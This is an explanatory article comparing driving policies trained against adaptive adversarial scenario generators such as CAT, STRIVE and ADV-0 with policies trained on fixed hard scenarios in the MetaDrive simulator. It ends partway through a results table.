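# Training a driving policy against a scenario generator that adapts to it, compared with training on fixed hard scenarios

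## Driving policies, scenarios and rare dangerous events

In self-driving research, adversarial training teaches a driving policy to cope with danger by surrounding the car with deliberately difficult traffic, which a program called the generator creates. Researchers can prepare that traffic once, as a fixed collection, or let the generator produce new difficulties as the policy improves. Nearly all of this work takes place in simulation.

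In a typical hard scenario, a car is travelling along a city street when a second car, slightly ahead in the next lane, cuts into the gap in front of it. The first car has perhaps two seconds to brake or move over. *CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training; Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a sudden cut-in like this as its main example. After training, the simulated car yielded and changed lane ahead of time.

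The car being trained is called the ego vehicle. A scenario consists of the road layout, the starting positions and the movements of the other road users over a few seconds. The driving policy is a learned function, in practice a neural network, that maps what the ego vehicle observes to steering and acceleration. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the policy receives distances from 72 simulated laser beams with a range of 50 metres, the car's speed, heading and steering angle, and the direction of the next two checkpoints on the route. It outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle or brake.

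Nobody gives the policy the correct response to a cut-in. In reinforcement learning the policy acts, the simulator scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with good results become more likely. The score for a single time step is the reward. One complete run, until the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time, is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. Zhang and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

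$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad R=d-\eta c$$

Here π is the driving policy, s the situation at each step and a the action. The reward R is the progress d towards the destination, minus a penalty η if a collision occurs (c is 1 if so, and 0 otherwise). The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over many episodes.

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives one point per metre of progress, 10 points for arriving and a small bonus for speed, and deducts 5 points for crashing or leaving the road. Without the speed bonus, an ego vehicle that brakes for the cut-in and then completes a 60-metre route scores 70 points. One that hits the other car after 25 metres scores 20, because the crash also ends the episode and it earns nothing for the rest of the route. Zhang and colleagues deduct 1 point for hitting a vehicle and 10 for leaving the road, while *Preference-Guided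 Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) deducts 10 for either, so returns from different papers are not directly comparable.

### What recorded traffic leaves out

Most recorded traffic, the obvious training material for a driving policy, is uneventful. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) observe that vehicles often just drive straight at constant speed. In *Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe natural driving data as mostly homogeneous and unchallenging, with very few risky scenarios.

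Rare failures have a weak effect on learning because the algorithm maximises average reward. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) point out that the expected reward can stay high despite a large penalty for failure, as long as failures are rare enough. Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one episode out of 10,000, and a reckless policy loses 100 points each time. The average loss is 0.01 points per episode. If the policy earns one point per metre, it can offset that loss by driving one centimetre further per episode.

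Training also gives a policy little practice with rare events. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) trains its driving policy for a million steps, or about 11,000 nine-second episodes at ten steps a second. The policy would therefore meet such a cut-in roughly once.

The usual way to train a driving policy on recorded traffic is log replay. The policy controls one car, the ego vehicle, and the simulator moves all the others along their recorded paths. As Li and colleagues put it, these vehicles follow the log "without any reaction to the surroundings". Their movements therefore make sense only if the policy keeps roughly the same timing as the human who originally drove the ego vehicle. If the policy brakes harder than the human did, the car behind does not slow down and may run into it. If the ego vehicle is 30 metres further back than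 it was in the recording, a car that cut in just ahead of the human now pulls in well ahead of the policy.

Zhang and colleagues ran three drivers through 100 unaltered recordings. The replayed human driver crashed in none of them. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule-based controller that mainly keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, crashed in 34%. A policy already trained on ordinary recordings crashed in 14%. Some of the controller's crashes probably happened because the replayed cars could not make way for a driver with different timing. A policy does learn something about crashes from recordings, since it crashes during log replay and learns from that. But the other cars repeat what they did when nothing went wrong, so the policy gets almost no practice with drivers who do something dangerous.

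MetaDrive, the simulator that Li and colleagues built, can instead start the other cars from their recorded positions and then control them with the Intelligent Driver Model, so that they respond to the ego vehicle. This should remove some of the artificial collisions, but a controller designed to keep its distance is unlikely to produce reckless cut-ins.

### The shared test bench

Many of the experiments on fixed and regenerated scenarios use MetaDrive with a few hundred scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection from the self-driving company Waymo. Each scene is a recorded clip, and altering the movements in it produces a new scenario.

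Ettinger and colleagues describe the dataset as more than 100,000 segments of 20 seconds each, sampled ten times a second in six US cities and totaling more than 570 hours. They selected the segments by searching a much larger body of driving data for particular events, such as a lane change or two paths crossing within a short time of each other. They kept merges, unprotected turns, close passes and hard accelerations, so even the "ordinary" traffic in these tests is busier than typical driving.

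The nine-second format comes from traffic forecasting. *MotionLM* (2023), a forecasting model, uses the first second of each window as context and predicts the other eight. Zhang and colleagues use the same division, keeping the first second as recorded and allowing changes to the other eight. This lets them use an existing forecasting model to propose what another car might plausibly do next. In every scene, the dataset marks one road user as relevant to the ego vehicle. That road user becomes the adversary, whose movements the generator changes to lower the driving policy's return. Zhang and colleagues use one adversary per scene on the grounds that most accidents involve two parties.

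Zhang and colleagues chose 500 scenes with complex interactions, 400 for training and 100 for testing. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also uses 400 scenes for training and 100 for testing. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* starts from Zhang and colleagues' 500 scenes and drops 130 in which the adversary's track is too short or already breaks the map boundaries. It trains on 300 of the remaining scenes and tests on the other 70.

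These collections are small. 400 nine-second scenes contain one hour of traffic, and the policy goes through that hour about 28 times in a million training steps. Under plain log replay, the other cars move identically on every pass.

Li and colleagues designed MetaDrive for speed at the expense of realistic images. It runs at up to 300 frames a second on a standard PC, and the driving policies in their experiments use laser distance measurements instead of camera images. Policies trained on more scenes drove better on unseen ones, and a policy trained on a single map did far worse on new maps than on its own. However, adding more artificially generated roads to the training set did not improve driving on the real Waymo scenes. A generator that keeps making new scenarios also increases their number and variety, so any comparison with fixed scenarios has to account for the possibility that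 some of the generator's benefit could come from variety alone, not from targeting the policy's weaknesses.

Some studies use other simulators. Niu and colleagues, for example, run highway recordings from the highD dataset in SUMO, with either two or six vehicles in each scenario.

### Crash rate, route completion and time to collision

The crash rate is the share of test episodes in which the ego vehicle collides. Route completion is the share of the planned route that the vehicle covers. Results need to include both, because a policy can reduce its crash rate by driving timidly and covering less of the route.

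Time to collision measures how close a situation came to a crash. It is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and course. For one car following another,

$$\text{time to collision}=\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

so a car 10 metres behind another and gaining on it at 5 metres a second has two seconds left. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* uses the measure in two ways. It picks out critical real scenes by a time to collision below 0.4 seconds, and it counts a near miss when an episode has a value below one second, or a distance under half a metre, without contact.

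Crash rates on this test bench are reported to more decimal places than its 100 test scenes can support. One extra crash raises the rate by a full percentage point, and a true crash rate of 15% has a sampling error of about three and a half points. Repeating the training with new random seeds averages out random variation in training, but it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of scenes, because every repetition is tested on the same hundred. When two methods are tested on the same scenes, that choice affects both, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either crash rate alone.

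Comparing numbers across papers is riskier. Zhang and colleagues report that the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 34% of unaltered scenes, while *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports 19%, although both studies used MetaDrive and Waymo recordings.

### Origins before 2023

Driving research took the idea of training against a learned opponent from simulated robotics. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained one policy, the protagonist, to control simple simulated bodies such as a hopping leg or a two-legged walker, and a second, the adversary, to push those bodies off balance. The two took turns learning, each against a fixed version of the other. The adversary's reward was the negative of the protagonist's. This arrangement, called a zero-sum game, is the basis of the min-max objective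 in later driving work.

Pinto and colleagues compared the most basic version of adversarial training to a student and an instructor fighting over the controls of a dual-control car. They used a learned adversary for efficiency, since an opponent trained to lower the policy's return finds the policy's worst cases, which random disturbances would seldom produce. On the four harder of their five tasks, the resulting policies earned a higher average return than ordinarily trained ones, even when tested without an adversary. The researchers also warned that a policy can overfit to an adversary that never changes, and that an adversary with too much force can make the task impossible.

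In a 2018 conference paper, Ma and colleagues applied the method to a very simple driving scenario. The ego vehicle had to keep or change lane on a straight three-lane road with no other cars. The adversary disturbed the ego vehicle's own steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. A "collision" meant leaving the road.

In the plain zero-sum version, some policies became too cautious and others never recovered from failures early in training. The adversary tended to settle on the maximum disturbance, and the driving policy then overfitted to it. Ma and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a bonus for staying below the maximum, so that it used strong disturbances only when weak ones no longer worked. Most of the four adversarial variants they tried produced policies that drove less safely and less efficiently than the policy trained with no adversary. Only one, which combined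 the bonus with training against the opponent's average past behaviour, improved safety, though it slightly reduced efficiency. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also departs from a strict zero-sum game, training a driving agent against an adversary whose goal is more than the reverse of the agent's.

Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used the other cars on the road as adversaries. These cars learned to make the car under test crash or arrive very late. They also had a personal reward for reaching their own destinations quickly and safely, which discouraged simple ramming. The car under test failed in 3.4% of test episodes with one harmless car nearby and in 78.1% with one trained adversary, while the adversary itself failed in only 2.8%. An adversary without the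 personal reward made the car under test fail 98% of the time and crashed just as often itself.

Wachi's experiment showed how to find failures, but it did not test whether training on them makes a driver safer, because its player followed fixed rules and did not learn. Zhang and colleagues, who cite both driving papers as predecessors, studied that question using a driving policy that learns and an adversary that moves through recorded streets.

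## What separates a fixed scenario set from one regenerated against the current policy

Training on a fixed scenario set and training on scenarios regenerated against the current policy pursue different objectives:

$$\underbrace{\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{f\sim q}\big[J(\pi,f)\big]}_{\text{fixed scenario set}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ J(\pi,f)}_{\text{regeneration}}$$

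As before, π is the driving policy and J its expected return, which now also depends on f, the behaviour of the other road users. The distribution q gives the share of each behaviour in the training set, for example 70% quiet traffic and 30% cut-ins. The feasible set 𝓕 contains every behaviour the adversary may use. The formula for a fixed set selects the policy π with the highest average J when f is drawn from q. The formula for regeneration, known as the min-max objective, finds the smallest J that any f in 𝓕 can produce for each policy, then selects the policy for which this smallest return is largest.

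In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the fixed-set formula as the standard form of learning to drive. In their view, replaying recordings, ordering scenarios by difficulty and adversarial training differ mainly in how they construct q. Regeneration then means that q changes when the policy does.

Hard scenarios alone do not make a training set adversarial in the min-max sense. Even if every scenario in a fixed set is a near-crash, the algorithm still maximises average performance over that set, and no step checks whether the policy has developed a new weakness since the set was built.

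The min-max objective protects only against behaviours in the feasible set, 𝓕. If 𝓕 contains only cut-ins, a policy can reach the optimum and still be unable to handle a car that runs a red light. Including impossible manoeuvres trains the policy for events that never happen, which is why Zhang and colleagues restrict the set to realistic traffic. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) also require that at least one policy could get through each scenario safely.

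Mei and colleagues write the usual adversarial objective in driving research as an average over recorded base scenes, minimised over the generator that alters them. Training then draws a scene at random and looks for a bad attack within it, rather than looking for the worst scene overall. A policy can therefore score well even if it always fails at one rare kind of junction.

Other objectives lie between the average and the worst case. Pinto and colleagues target the conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst few per cent of cases. Giving their adversary more force shifts training towards a smaller and worse share of cases, and giving it none restores ordinary training. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), a purely random adversary also reduces the problem to ordinary maximisation, but the resulting policy is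 less robust.

### The braking and swerving game

A small invented game shows how the two objectives can lead to different driving. The adversary has two attacks: a car ahead cuts in, or a tailgater follows so closely that it will hit an ego vehicle that slows down. The ego vehicle can brake or swerve, and must commit before it can tell which attack is coming. Its returns are:

| | Cut-in | Tailgater |
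|---|---|---|
| Brake | 8 | 2 |
| Swerve | 3 | 7 |

A policy trained on cut-ins alone learns to brake, because 8 beats 3. When it meets a tailgater, it scores 2.

Adding tailgaters to the fixed set doesn't change the policy's behavior until they make up half of it. If a share c of the scenarios are cut-ins, braking scores 2 + 6c on average and swerving scores 7 − 4c. At 60% cut-ins, braking averages 5.6 and swerving 4.6, so the policy still brakes every time. Below 50% cut-ins, it swerves every time and scores only 3 when a car cuts in.

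If the policy brakes with probability p, its expected return is 3 + 5p against a cut-in and 7 − 5p against a tailgater, and the adversary chooses whichever is lower. Both equal 5 at p = 0.4. The adversary chooses the tailgater when p is higher and the cut-in when p is lower, and in either case the expected return is below 5. The min-max policy therefore brakes 40% of the time and guarantees an expected return of 5.

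A fixed set with equal numbers of cut-ins and tailgaters gives an average of

$$\tfrac12(3+5p)+\tfrac12(7-5p)=5$$

whatever p is. The robust policy scores 5 on this set, but so does one that always brakes and would score 2 against a determined tailgater. The set permits the robust mixture without pushing the policy towards it. Nor would a better choice of proportions help, since any other split rewards always braking or always swerving.

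Regenerating scenarios does put pressure on the policy, but the result depends on how fast each side learns. Suppose each side in turn switches completely to its best reply. The policy brakes, so the adversary sends a tailgater and the return falls to 2. The policy learns to swerve and earns 7. The adversary goes back to cut-ins, which cuts the return to 3. The policy then returns to braking and earns 8, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The four returns average 5, the same as the min-max value, so an averaged training curve could look reassuring. Yet whenever training stops, the final policy either always brakes, with a worst-case return of 2, or always swerves, with a worst-case return of 3.

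Small policy updates work better if the adversary finds the worst attack again after each one. For a policy that always brakes, that attack is the tailgater, so each update reduces braking a little and raises the guaranteed return. Once braking drops below 40%, the cut-in becomes the worst attack and the next update increases braking again, so the policy stays near 40%.

Real training lies somewhere between these extremes. The two sides take turns, as in the robotics experiments of Pinto and colleagues. *UACER* (2025), a paper on stabilising this kind of training, describes the alternation as a source of instability and poor convergence. Training against a mixture of past opponents, as Ma and colleagues did, can reduce the cycling.

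The adversary can also choose less strictly. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* presents ADV-0, which selects an attack with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), where J is the ego vehicle's estimated return and τ is the temperature. In the game, against a policy that always brakes, this rule picks the tailgater 99.8% of the time at τ = 1, 65% at τ = 10 and 51.5% at τ = 100. At a high enough temperature, it picks both attacks about equally often however the policy drives, so training is much like training on the half-and-half set.

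#### How far the game carries over to driving

The policy can guarantee 5 only if it can randomise. TD3, the learning algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used, produces a single action for each observation, apart from noise added during training. In the game, such a policy can guarantee only 3, by always swerving. If the adversary had to commit first and the policy could respond, the policy would get at least 7. The order of "max" and "min" therefore matters when neither side can randomise. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order makes no difference in a finite zero-sum game when both sides can randomise, and here both orders then give 5. On a real road, a policy without randomness might still find a compromise, such as braking gently while moving over.

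At the solution, the policy brakes 40% of the time and the adversary uses each attack half the time. Neither can do better by changing alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), a two-player zero-sum game of the kind used in adversarial training always has one if the numbers of states and actions are finite. Steering and acceleration are continuous, so that result does not directly cover driving policies. Even when an equilibrium exists, finding it with neural networks can be prohibitively difficult, according to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*.

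The game also leaves out real drivers' ability to see what is happening, which often helps them. A policy that recognises the attack in time can brake for cut-ins and swerve for tailgaters, earning 8 and 7. It would learn to do that from a fixed set with plenty of both, without an adversary. In conflicts of this kind, the reason to regenerate scenarios is to find attacks that the fixed set lacks.

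Even for the original game, worst-case return is not the only sensible criterion. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) connects training methods to classical rules for decisions under ignorance. Randomising the environment uniformly corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely, and min-max training corresponds to Wald's maximin rule. The paper's own method follows Savage's minimax regret, where regret is the gap between the return achieved and the best achievable in the same environment. Braking in front of a tailgater has a regret of 5 (7 minus 2), and so does swerving when a car cuts in (8 minus 3). The policy with the smallest worst-case regret therefore brakes half the time, although it guarantees a return of only 4.5.

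### From log replay to a learning generator

Dennis and colleagues also supply a definition that separates fixed from regenerated training. They call it an environment policy:

$$\Lambda:\Pi\rightarrow\Delta(\Theta^{T})$$

Here Π is the set of possible policies, Θᵀ is the set of possible sequences of environment settings, and Δ means "probability distributions over". The function Λ takes the current policy and returns a distribution of environments to train it in. In driving, the settings would be the movements of the other cars. Λ returns the same distribution for every policy under uniform randomisation, while for a min-max adversary it returns the environment in which the current policy gets the least reward.

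This suggests a simple test. Halfway through training, replace the policy with one that drives very differently, let it run for a while, and see whether the scenarios it receives change as a result. The common training methods fall into the following order:

| Training traffic | Set before training | Follows the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | The recorded movements | Nothing |
| Fixed adversarial set | The altered movements | Nothing |
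| Fixed sequence of distributions | Each distribution and when it starts | Nothing |
| Fixed library, resampled by recent failures | The scenarios | How often each scenario comes up |
| Frozen generator | The generator's parameters | Which of its outputs the policy meets |
| Learning generator | The rule for updating the generator | The generator's parameters and its outputs |

Under log replay, the other cars follow the same paths whichever policy is driving. Cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model react to the ego vehicle within an episode, but they apply the same rule to every policy, and their reactions don't produce new scenarios between episodes.

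A fixed adversarial set usually targets a driver other than the policy in training. Zhang and colleagues built such a set for comparison by computing paths that would collide with the recorded human driver. Like ordinary log replay, these attacks depend on the human's timing, so they can miss a policy that drives faster or slower.

A fixed sequence changes the scenarios at preset training steps. Ye and colleagues train their policy in six stages over 300,000 steps, a schedule that outperformed CAT in their experiments. From step 25,000 to step 75,000, for instance, the policy gets smooth, well-spaced traffic, whether or not it has mastered the dense traffic of the opening stage. The researchers derived the stages from a search in which many earlier policies competed, so the schedule reflects how policies tend to learn but doesn't respond to the one being trained.

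Resampling a fixed library is the mildest form of adaptation because it changes only how often each scenario appears. Mei and colleagues describe earlier methods that weight scenarios by past rewards or by the learning algorithm's prediction errors. They object that past results become outdated as the policy changes. Their own sampler extracts features from the current network, which they call a behavioural fingerprint, and uses them to predict the policy's chance of success in each scenario before running it.

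In the braking and swerving game, a resampled library can match a generator exactly if it contains both attacks and always favours the one that currently harms the policy most. But reweighting the library cannot produce a tailgater if it contains none.

Research on maze-like training environments has examined this limit. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) lists separately how each method generates environments and how it selects among them. One widely used method generates them at random and adapts only the selection. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a drawback of this method, which is that it can replay an environment only after the underlying distribution has happened to produce it. A more advanced adversary in the same study also randomly edits environments it has already stored, so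 it can explore beyond those samples.

A generator provides more attacks to choose from than most stored libraries. If the generator is frozen, the driving policy influences which attacks are used in training, but not which ones the generator is likely to propose. The policy influences both when the generator keeps learning. ADV-0, for example, updates its traffic model after every five policy updates to make movements that lower the current policy's return more likely.

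A method can combine fixed and adaptive elements. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* tunes the generator before policy training, then uses it to generate attacks against the latest policy. A preset schedule determines how aggressive the attacks are and how often they occur, so overall difficulty changes with training time rather than in response to the policy.

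### Is CAT closed-loop or static?

Zhang and colleagues call their method, CAT, closed-loop, but *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* groups it in the introduction with methods that train against a "static distribution". The paper's appendix describes CAT as choosing attacks against the latest policy without updating its generator.

The appendix is more accurate. For each episode, CAT takes 32 candidate paths from a frozen forecasting model and picks the one that best combines plausibility with a likely collision, based on the ego vehicle's last five runs through the scene. If a different policy took over, CAT would soon choose different paths, so it meets the test for regeneration, although the model that proposes the candidates stays static.

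If the frozen model proposes the same 32 paths each time it sees a scene, 400 training scenes yield at most 12,800 attacks. Training with CAT would then resemble choosing attacks from a large fixed library based on the current policy's behaviour. CAT also draws scenes at random, so a scene the policy has mastered comes up as often as one where it keeps crashing. A learning generator could help because an improving policy may eventually have weaknesses only in situations the frozen model almost never proposes.

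Whether a scenario set counts as fixed or regenerated also depends on how researchers use the generator. Ye and colleagues ran CAT on 400 Waymo scenes to produce 658 dangerous variants for the pool used in their fixed schedule. They also separately trained policies with CAT as a comparison method, in which it regenerated scenarios during training.

Scenarios regenerated against the current policy match it only approximately. ADV-0 scores attacks using the last five runs through each scene. Training passes through each scene only about 28 times in a million steps, so those five runs can span nearly a fifth of the training. Learning algorithms such as TD3 add a further delay because they store and reuse past experience. After the adversary changes, the policy still learns partly from attacks aimed at its earlier versions.

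## Choosing a new attack for each episode with a frozen traffic model

A brute-force search for the worst attack on a driving policy would run the policy against every movement another car could make. CAT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, narrows the search to 32 paths and ranks them without running the policy against any of them. *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) uses the same forecasting model as CAT and the same numbers of candidate paths and stored runs. Mei and colleagues (2026) reuse CAT's scoring formula but also require that the scenario be solvable.

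### From the lowest return to the likeliest collision

Zhang and colleagues replace the inner part of the min-max objective, the search for the lowest return, with a probability problem. They assume that the policy always heads for its destination and that a crash ends the episode. An episode without a crash then earns the reward for the full distance, so only a crash can lower the return. Many paths might cause a crash, and CAT looks for the one that would be most probable in real traffic, given that a collision happened.

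Let X be the map and the first second of movement, Y_adv the adversary's path over the next eight seconds, Y_ego the ego vehicle's path over the same period, and C the event that they collide. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(Y_{ego},Y_{adv}\mid C,X)=\frac{P(C\mid Y_{ego},Y_{adv})\;P(Y_{ego},Y_{adv}\mid X)}{P(C\mid X)}$$

The denominator is the same for every path, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Splitting the joint probability of the two paths leaves three factors:

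$$P(Y_{ego},Y_{adv}\mid C,X)\;\propto\;\underbrace{P(Y_{adv}\mid X)}_{\text{traffic prior}}\;\underbrace{P(Y_{ego}\mid Y_{adv},X)}_{\text{ego estimate}}\;\underbrace{P(C\mid Y_{ego},Y_{adv})}_{\text{collision likelihood}}$$

The split follows from the chain rule and would hold for any two vehicles. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the ego vehicle responds to the adversary but the adversary does not respond to the ego vehicle. This assumption lets CAT set the adversary's path first and then estimate how the ego vehicle would drive.

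The traffic prior comes from DenseTNT, a forecasting model trained in advance. It uses the map and the first second of movement to predict 32 places the adversary could reach, a path to each, and a probability for each destination. CAT uses the destination's probability as the probability of the path, so the prior depends mostly on where the adversary ends up rather than how it gets there. Zhang and colleagues' published code loads the pretrained model from a file.

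To estimate how the ego vehicle will drive, CAT stores the vehicle's last five runs through each scene and weights each run by how probable its actions were under the policy. A forecasting model would give a poor estimate because it predicts how humans drive, and a half-trained policy doesn't drive like a human. The formula calls for the ego vehicle's response to each particular candidate, but the stored runs are responses to earlier attacks, and CAT uses the same five for all 32 candidates. It therefore assumes that the ego vehicle will drive much as it did on recent runs.

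To compute the collision likelihood, CAT lays a candidate path over a stored run and looks for the first time step k at which the outlines of the two cars overlap. The likelihood is 0.99 to the power k, or zero if the outlines never overlap. Zhang and colleagues discount later collisions because the forecast becomes less certain over time. The discount is mild, since a collision at step 80, the end of the eight seconds, still has a likelihood of 0.45.

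Candidate i therefore receives the score

$$\text{score}_i=p_i\sum_{j=1}^{5}w_j\,c_{ij},\qquad c_{ij}=\begin{cases}0.99^{\,k_{ij}} & \text{if path } i \text{ hits run } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where p is the traffic prior and w the weight of a stored run.

### One training episode

The algorithm repeats these steps until the policy stops improving:

1. Draw a recorded scene at random and fetch the ego vehicle's last five runs through it.
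2. Feed the first second of the scene to the forecasting model, which returns 32 paths and their probabilities.
3. Compare every path with every stored run, 160 pairs in all, and note the first overlap in each pair.
4. Compute the scores and select the path with the highest.
5. Reset the simulator, replace the adversary's recorded path with the selected one and let the policy drive.
6. Update the policy from that episode and store the new run in place of the oldest.

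Stoler and colleagues, who trained with CAT for comparison, report that when no candidate hits any stored run, CAT picks the one that comes closest. They also describe a warm-up in which only some episodes contain an attack. The probability of an attack rises during training on a preset schedule, so only the choice of attack adapts to the policy.

### Three candidate paths

Suppose the forecasting model offers three paths instead of 32, and CAT has stored two equally weighted runs instead of five.

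| Path | Traffic prior | Stored runs it hits | First contact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | Neither | – | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | One | Step 40 | 0.3 × ½ × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.100 |
| C | 0.1 | Both | Step 20 | 0.1 × (½ + ½) × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.082 |

CAT selects path B. Path C is more likely to hit, and without the prior it would score higher, 0.82 to 0.33. But B is three times as common in ordinary traffic, which slightly outweighs that difference.

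The policy now trains against B and learns to avoid it. Once B would miss every stored run, it scores zero. If C still hits both runs, its score of 0.082 is the highest and CAT selects C. The adversary has changed its attack without any change to the traffic model's parameters. The switch may take a few passes through the scene, because B keeps its score until the run it hits drops out of storage.

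The policy might then learn to avoid C by moving into path A, the most ordinary of the three. If A hits one of the two stored runs at step 40, it scores 0.20 and immediately becomes the preferred attack. The prior thus steers training towards mistakes that would cause collisions in common traffic.

However, it only ranks the candidates and doesn't exclude any. If A hits nothing, a path with a prior of 0.001 that hits a single run still outranks it. CAT can therefore select very unlikely movements when the likely ones are harmless, which may make its attacks less realistic.

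### Why generation time decides what is feasible

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, a leading way to generate dangerous traffic before CAT. STRIVE uses a learned model of how all the vehicles in a scene move together, which represents each vehicle's future by a short list of numbers. It adjusts those numbers little by little until some vehicle collides with the driving system under attack. After every adjustment, it has to recompute all the paths one time step at a time and run the driving system through the new traffic. A scene with ten vehicles took six to seven minutes.

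Zhang and colleagues compared CAT with STRIVE on 100 test scenes. They also adapted M2I, a forecasting method that predicts the ego vehicle's reaction from human driving data. The table gives the share of scenes in which each of three drivers crashed.

| Traffic | Replayed human | Rule-based controller | Trained policy | Seconds per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 34% | 14% | – |
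| M2I | 47% | 41% | 19% | 0.41 |
| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% | 153.10 |
| CAT, one stored run | 91% | 71% | 62% | 0.66 |
| CAT, five stored runs | 91% | 86% | 69% | 3.34 |

With five runs, CAT matched STRIVE's success rate about 46 times faster. A million training steps contain about 11,000 episodes. Generating an attack for each would take ten hours at CAT's 3.34 seconds per attack and nearly 20 days at STRIVE's 153 seconds. It would be practical to attack 400 training scenes once with STRIVE, which would take about 17 hours, but too slow to repeat the attacks on every pass. Rempe and colleagues, who developed STRIVE, used their scenarios as a fixed set. They generated the set against one version of a rule-based planner and then used it to retune that planner.

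CAT probably takes less time during training than the 3.34 seconds measured in the test. Five runs took almost exactly five times as long as one, which suggests that most of the test time went to driving the runs and the forecasting that accompanies it. In training, those runs already exist because each was an earlier episode.

CAT also works with a wide range of learning methods because it needs only a record of where the ego vehicle went and how probable its actions were under the policy. It doesn't need gradients through the simulator or the policy.

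STRIVE takes longer than CAT, but unlike CAT, it adjusts all the surrounding vehicles together, uses the search to determine which one attacks, and then looks for a path by which the ego vehicle could have escaped.

### How well stored runs predict the policy

The same comparison tests CAT's decision to rely on stored runs. Using M2I's predictions, which are based on human driving, raised the trained policy's crash rate only from 14% to 19%, while using a single stored run raised it to 62%. Using five stored runs instead of one made no difference against the replayed human, who drives identically every time, but it helped against the two drivers that respond to traffic.

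*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* includes a more direct check, although its method, ADV-0, uses the stored runs to estimate return instead of collision probability. The researchers compared those estimates with 12,800 simulated drives in which the policy could react to the attack. The estimates correctly identified the more damaging of two candidates 80% of the time. The ego vehicle's average return was 29.9 under attacks selected by the estimates and 27.6 under attacks selected by full simulation. Estimating from stored runs therefore yields attacks nearly as damaging as the best candidates, with a small fraction of the computation that full simulation needs.

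Later studies found CAT's attacks weaker against responsive drivers than Zhang and colleagues had reported. In the ADV-0 experiments, CAT raised the crash rate from 17% to 37% for a trained policy and from 19% to 43% for the rule-based controller. Stoler and colleagues measured a rise from 21% to 46% for a policy trained without an adversary. Both studies confirm that CAT usually hits a replayed human driver, in 90% and 82% of scenes. Different policies and settings may explain part of the gap, but the reported attack success rate of 69% is probably not typical.

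### One attacker, fixed in advance

CAT's only attacker is the vehicle that the Waymo dataset marks in each scene, even if another car is better placed to attack. The remaining traffic moves only to stay out of the attacker's way.

*LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1, to choose the attacker. The model writes a short program that picks out the most dangerous vehicle from the vehicles' positions and speeds, so it does not have to process each scene itself. The researchers run the program on many scenes, measure how often the resulting attacks succeed, and return the result to the model, which uses it to revise the program after generating a critique. One round took 4.4 hours on average, about half of it simulation. In one scene, where the ego vehicle was turning left across oncoming traffic, the finished program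 chose an oncoming car, which hit the ego vehicle. A rule based on the shortest time to collision instead chose a car from a side road, which did not hit it.

From there the method is the same as CAT's, with the same forecasting model, stored runs and three factors. Scoring took about 0.2 seconds per scene for one attacker and 0.26 for two. The program chooses which vehicles will attack before policy training begins, so only the attackers' paths adapt to the policy.

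When the program chose one attacker, the attacks on a trained policy succeeded in 45% of scenes, compared with 38% for the time-to-collision rule and 22% for a random choice. A second attacker raised the rate to 51%, and five attackers raised it to only 55%. Mei and colleagues did not test using the vehicle that the dataset already marks. Their single attacker hit the replayed human driver in 64% of scenes, while CAT achieved 82% to 91% with the marked vehicle in other studies. The scenes differ, but these results give no reason to think that the program's choice is better than the marked vehicle.

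They then trained policies on 385 recorded scenes and the attacks made from them, and tested the policies on 100 other scenes. "Kinetic field" in the table is a formula for the danger each moving vehicle poses.

| Training traffic | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Route completion, ordinary traffic | Crash rate, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 22.6% | 74.5% | 45.1% |
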